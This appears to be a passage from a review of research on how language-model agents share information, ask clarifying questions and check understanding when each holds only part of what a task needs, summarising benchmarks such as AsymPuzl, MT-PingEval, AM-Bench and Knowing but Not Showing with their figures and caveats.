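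GPT-5 sent its whole view at once and finished 29 of 30 puzzles with 20 shapes within two turns. Llama 3.3 70B solved every five-shape puzzle with the same feedback but no 20-shape puzzle. On the larger puzzles, it exchanged a few shapes at a time, and mistakes accumulated over the longer conversation.

Cadet and colleagues also added shapes that did not belong to the puzzle. With three of these in the first agent's list, Claude 3.5's success fell from 100 to 23 per cent, because it usually treated its own list as correct. GPT-5 still solved every puzzle. In one puzzle, it asked its partner to give each shape's colour or mark the shape as invalid. The test shows that strong models can reliably share and combine a short list, but not that they can choose what to say, since the task never required that choice.

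*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a logic puzzle for two agents on opposite sides of a table. They must put several objects into four bins, but each agent can reach only two bins and knows only some of the rules. For example, one may know that the toy bear goes in the top-left bin, and the other that the cup goes in the same bin as the bear, so neither can work out alone where the cup goes. Each message uses up a turn, so choosing messages well matters more.

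Peng and colleagues trained small models on solutions from a planning program. With their best communicating model, Llama 3.1 8B, 79 per cent of statements were redundant when the agents could tell each other things but not ask questions, and 60 per cent were redundant when they could do both. To avoid repeating itself, an agent has to keep track of what its partner already knows.

A speaker may also say things that are false or irrelevant. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) study a game in which three directors each see one side of a block structure and instruct a builder, so nobody starts with the full goal. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the team raised completion of the structure by 5.8 percentage points over 20 turns, while a single builder that saw all three sides raised it by 62.4 points.

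Splitting the information accounts for less than half of this drop. When all four agents could see every side but the directors still had to give instructions, the gain was only 10.1 points. The further fall to 5.8 with split information could be chance, given the wide margins of error. The single builder also had a program that suggested legal moves, so the comparison overstates how much the team lost by having to communicate.

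VanderHoeven and colleagues sorted the directors' mistakes using the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation: be truthful, be relevant, say the right amount and be clear. The mistakes were accidental, unlike the hints and irony that linguists often use the maxims to explain.

Moves failed more often when a director got a block's colour, size or layer wrong, or kept giving instructions after its own side was complete. Long messages from one untrained model led to more failures by a GPT-4.1-mini builder but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Giving two instructions at once, which makes a message ambiguous, had almost no effect on either builder. Even a better builder, which can make sense of a confusing message, cannot recover a fact that the director got wrong.

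Prompting the builder to consider whether each message was accurate, relevant and clear raised the team's gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini gave the instructions. When GPT-5.4-mini gave them, the gain hardly changed (7.9 against 8.4). This may be because the newer model's messages needed less interpretation, but the test used only 20 structures.

### Asking a partner for what is missing

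Asking can be easier than telling, because an agent can identify what it doesn't know more easily than what its partner doesn't know. Peng and colleagues compared four sets of rights in their puzzle. These are the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B when it wrote out its reasoning before each move.

| What both agents may do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| tell and ask | 58.7% |
| ask, and tell only in reply | 56.7% |
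| tell only | 37.0% |
| neither | 38.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from letting agents ask for information. But when the model did not write out its reasoning, agents that could neither share information nor ask for it had a success rate of 84.7 per cent, higher than any team that communicated. Peng and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns and repeated guesses. Success in this puzzle is therefore a poor measure of how well two agents communicate.

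Thirty people who played with the trained agents had a similar experience. They solved 92 per cent of puzzles with an agent that could tell and ask and 91 per cent with a silent one, in about the same number of steps. But with the silent agent, the game rejected almost twice as many attempted placements, and people found the agent's behaviour more confusing. They also kept sending it messages, about three per game, although it never replied.

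Being able to ask questions helps an agent little if its partner can't answer or ask in return. When one agent could only volunteer information and the other could only ask and reply, the pair solved 41 per cent of puzzles. Pairs of agents with the same communication abilities solved 65 and 83 per cent under the same conditions.

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, argue more strongly for asking questions. In their simulated homes, a leader sees every object and guides a follower that sees only two metres ahead. The leader reached the target in 35 of 100 tasks, and the follower in 17. In a typical failure, the leader said "left" from its own point of view, and the follower walked into a wall.

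The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful attempts and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both. Baek and colleagues conclude that the questions caused the success, but these figures show only a correlation. They did not report success rates for teams that differed only in whether the follower could ask questions. The follower may ask more when it can see more landmarks to ask about, and those tasks may be easier anyway.

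The follower reached the target in 11 tasks alone and in six more with the leader's help, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles. Its prompt contained both agents' views with an instruction to keep them apart, so the experiment did not fully separate what the two agents knew.

### Checking before acting

An agent can ask a question and still misunderstand the answer. A conversation with more turns gives agents more chances to catch such mistakes, and Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested in *MT-PingEval* whether language models use those chances. Each of two players could send up to 128 tokens in total, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt a competent team, because the players could spread the two-turn conversation over the extra turns. They should do better if they use the extra turns to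 respond to each other.

In most of the five games, the models did no better with more turns. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before each message, its accuracy on questions about two images fell from 61.5 per cent with two turns to 58.8 per cent with 16. In two games where one player had to identify the image that the other described, every model did worse with more turns. The main reason was that players stopped early. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, although the prompt told players to be sure before answering.

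More turns helped in a game where two players each had a list of people and had to find the one person on both lists. But the models mostly named one person after another until they found a match, and sometimes accepted a match without comparing all the details. A program that named people at random did better over 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

Eisenstein and colleagues considered whether the models agreed too readily with each other. This probably does not explain the results, because in a chess game that would have revealed such a tendency, the models accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. People playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, using about 60 words in total. They chose among more photographs than the models did, but they spoke aloud, had no limit on words or turns, and never had to say that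 there was no match.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and smaller models, though newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. The strict limits also prevented agents from sending everything, which had worked for GPT-5 in AsymPuzl.

A separate program can do some of the checking. Peng and colleagues had their model propose four actions at each step, and a *verifier* picked the first that passed its tests. It rejected moves that an agent could not physically make, statements that repeated known facts, and placements that contradicted the rules. It also combined rules. For example, if the bear had to be in the same row as the cup, and the cup in the same row as the ball, it inferred that the bear and the ball had to share a row.

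With the verifier, agents that could tell and ask solved 89.3 per cent of puzzles instead of 58.7. Across all the models and sets of rights, the gain was between 10 and 40 percentage points. The share of redundant statements also fell, from 60 to 39 per cent. Many of the failures were therefore bookkeeping errors that a simple program could catch. But the verifier checks only an agent's own next action and cannot detect whether a partner has misunderstood a message. It also works only on tasks with formal rules.

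### Assistants with vague instructions

People often leave out what an assistant needs to know. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had to rephrase a question to an AI research tool. In 176 of them, the final version included information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope such as a time period or population.

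Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing tests and gave the resulting questions to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The table shows how the agents handled the vaguest versions of the questions in one test.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and answered | Answered without mentioning the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
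| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked just 1.7 per cent of the time. The omissions also affected the answers. For example, when a question about the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly across the whole experiment, so a user could receive an answer that was well sourced but did not address their question.

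No agent could have recovered every missing detail by itself, so the lower scores measure how much the details mattered. The agents' mistake was that they rarely asked questions. However, DR Tulu does not accept follow-up messages, so asking a question would have ended its task.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out computer tasks such as setting file permissions. The study made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks unclear and tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 20,160 runs. Each model worked in four *harnesses*, programs that manage a model's tools and the information it receives.

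When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the original constraints fell by 73. The agents usually finished the work but broke a rule that the user had left vague or had not mentioned. An agent can't ask about a rule unless something suggests that the rule might exist.

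Some agents did ask for clarification, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what replies would have been worth:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,(F-J)\bigr].$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness when the task was fully specified. If an agent asks in 30 per cent of runs, fails in all of those, and would succeed in 80 per cent of them with full information, the estimated gain is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. On these estimates, replies would help agents complete much unfinished work but would prevent few of the constraint violations. The calculation optimistically assumes that one question reveals everything the user left unsaid.

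Training can make models ask more clarifying questions. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in a standard test. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases. It beat the other methods compared on both measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much the reply raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Unlike REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also takes into account the later questions that a reply makes useful.

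Such methods are easier to test with a simulated user who has a complete list of goals. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), for example, one language model asks questions and another, given the human's goals, answers them. But real users may not know the answer until they see a draft.

Asking more questions is also not always better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous references and preferred to act on a guess, while language models sometimes asked. Some of the people's guesses led to extra work later. Whether guessing is a mistake depends on how much a wrong guess wastes, as with the robot and its two keys.

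### Poor reasoning or a habit of answering

These failures have two main explanations. Models may reason poorly about what others know or mean, or they may recognise the gap in information and answer anyway because training rewarded answering. If the second explanation is right, a model should do well when asked directly about the gap.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When simply told to answer, they gave an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions.

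This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. If a model flags 75 per cent of ambiguous questions and 60 per cent of clear ones, a flag raises the odds that a question is ambiguous by only a quarter. Su and Cardie blame rewards in training but did not train any models to test this. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

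Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence for the habit explanation. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. A harness doesn't change a model's parameters, so at least part of the reluctance to ask seems to depend on how developers set the model up. But a harness can also change what information the model sees, and so how easily the model spots a gap. CLEAT shows that training can change how often a model asks too, but the trained model also became better at judging when to ask, so it may have learned to recognise gaps as well as to mention them.

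A habit of answering can't explain all the failures. The questions in SpatialToM are directly about what a partner knows, and GPT-6 Astra still attributed definite beliefs to partners that they could not have had. The agents in Peng and colleagues' puzzle had been trained to communicate but still repeated themselves and misapplied rules.

A small test suggests a third possibility, that a model can reason correctly about its partner when asked but fail to use the result when planning. Yin and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra two videos in which two agents each had to fetch one of two objects from separate cabinets, without talking. The partner would go to the object it had seen someone put away, so the other agent should choose the other cabinet. The model correctly predicted where the partner would go in each video when asked, but when it had to give a plan, it chose the same cabinet both times,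 which in one video was the partner's. The model had nobody to question and no reward for a quick answer, so reluctance to ask can't explain the mistake. Two videos are too few to show how common this failure is.
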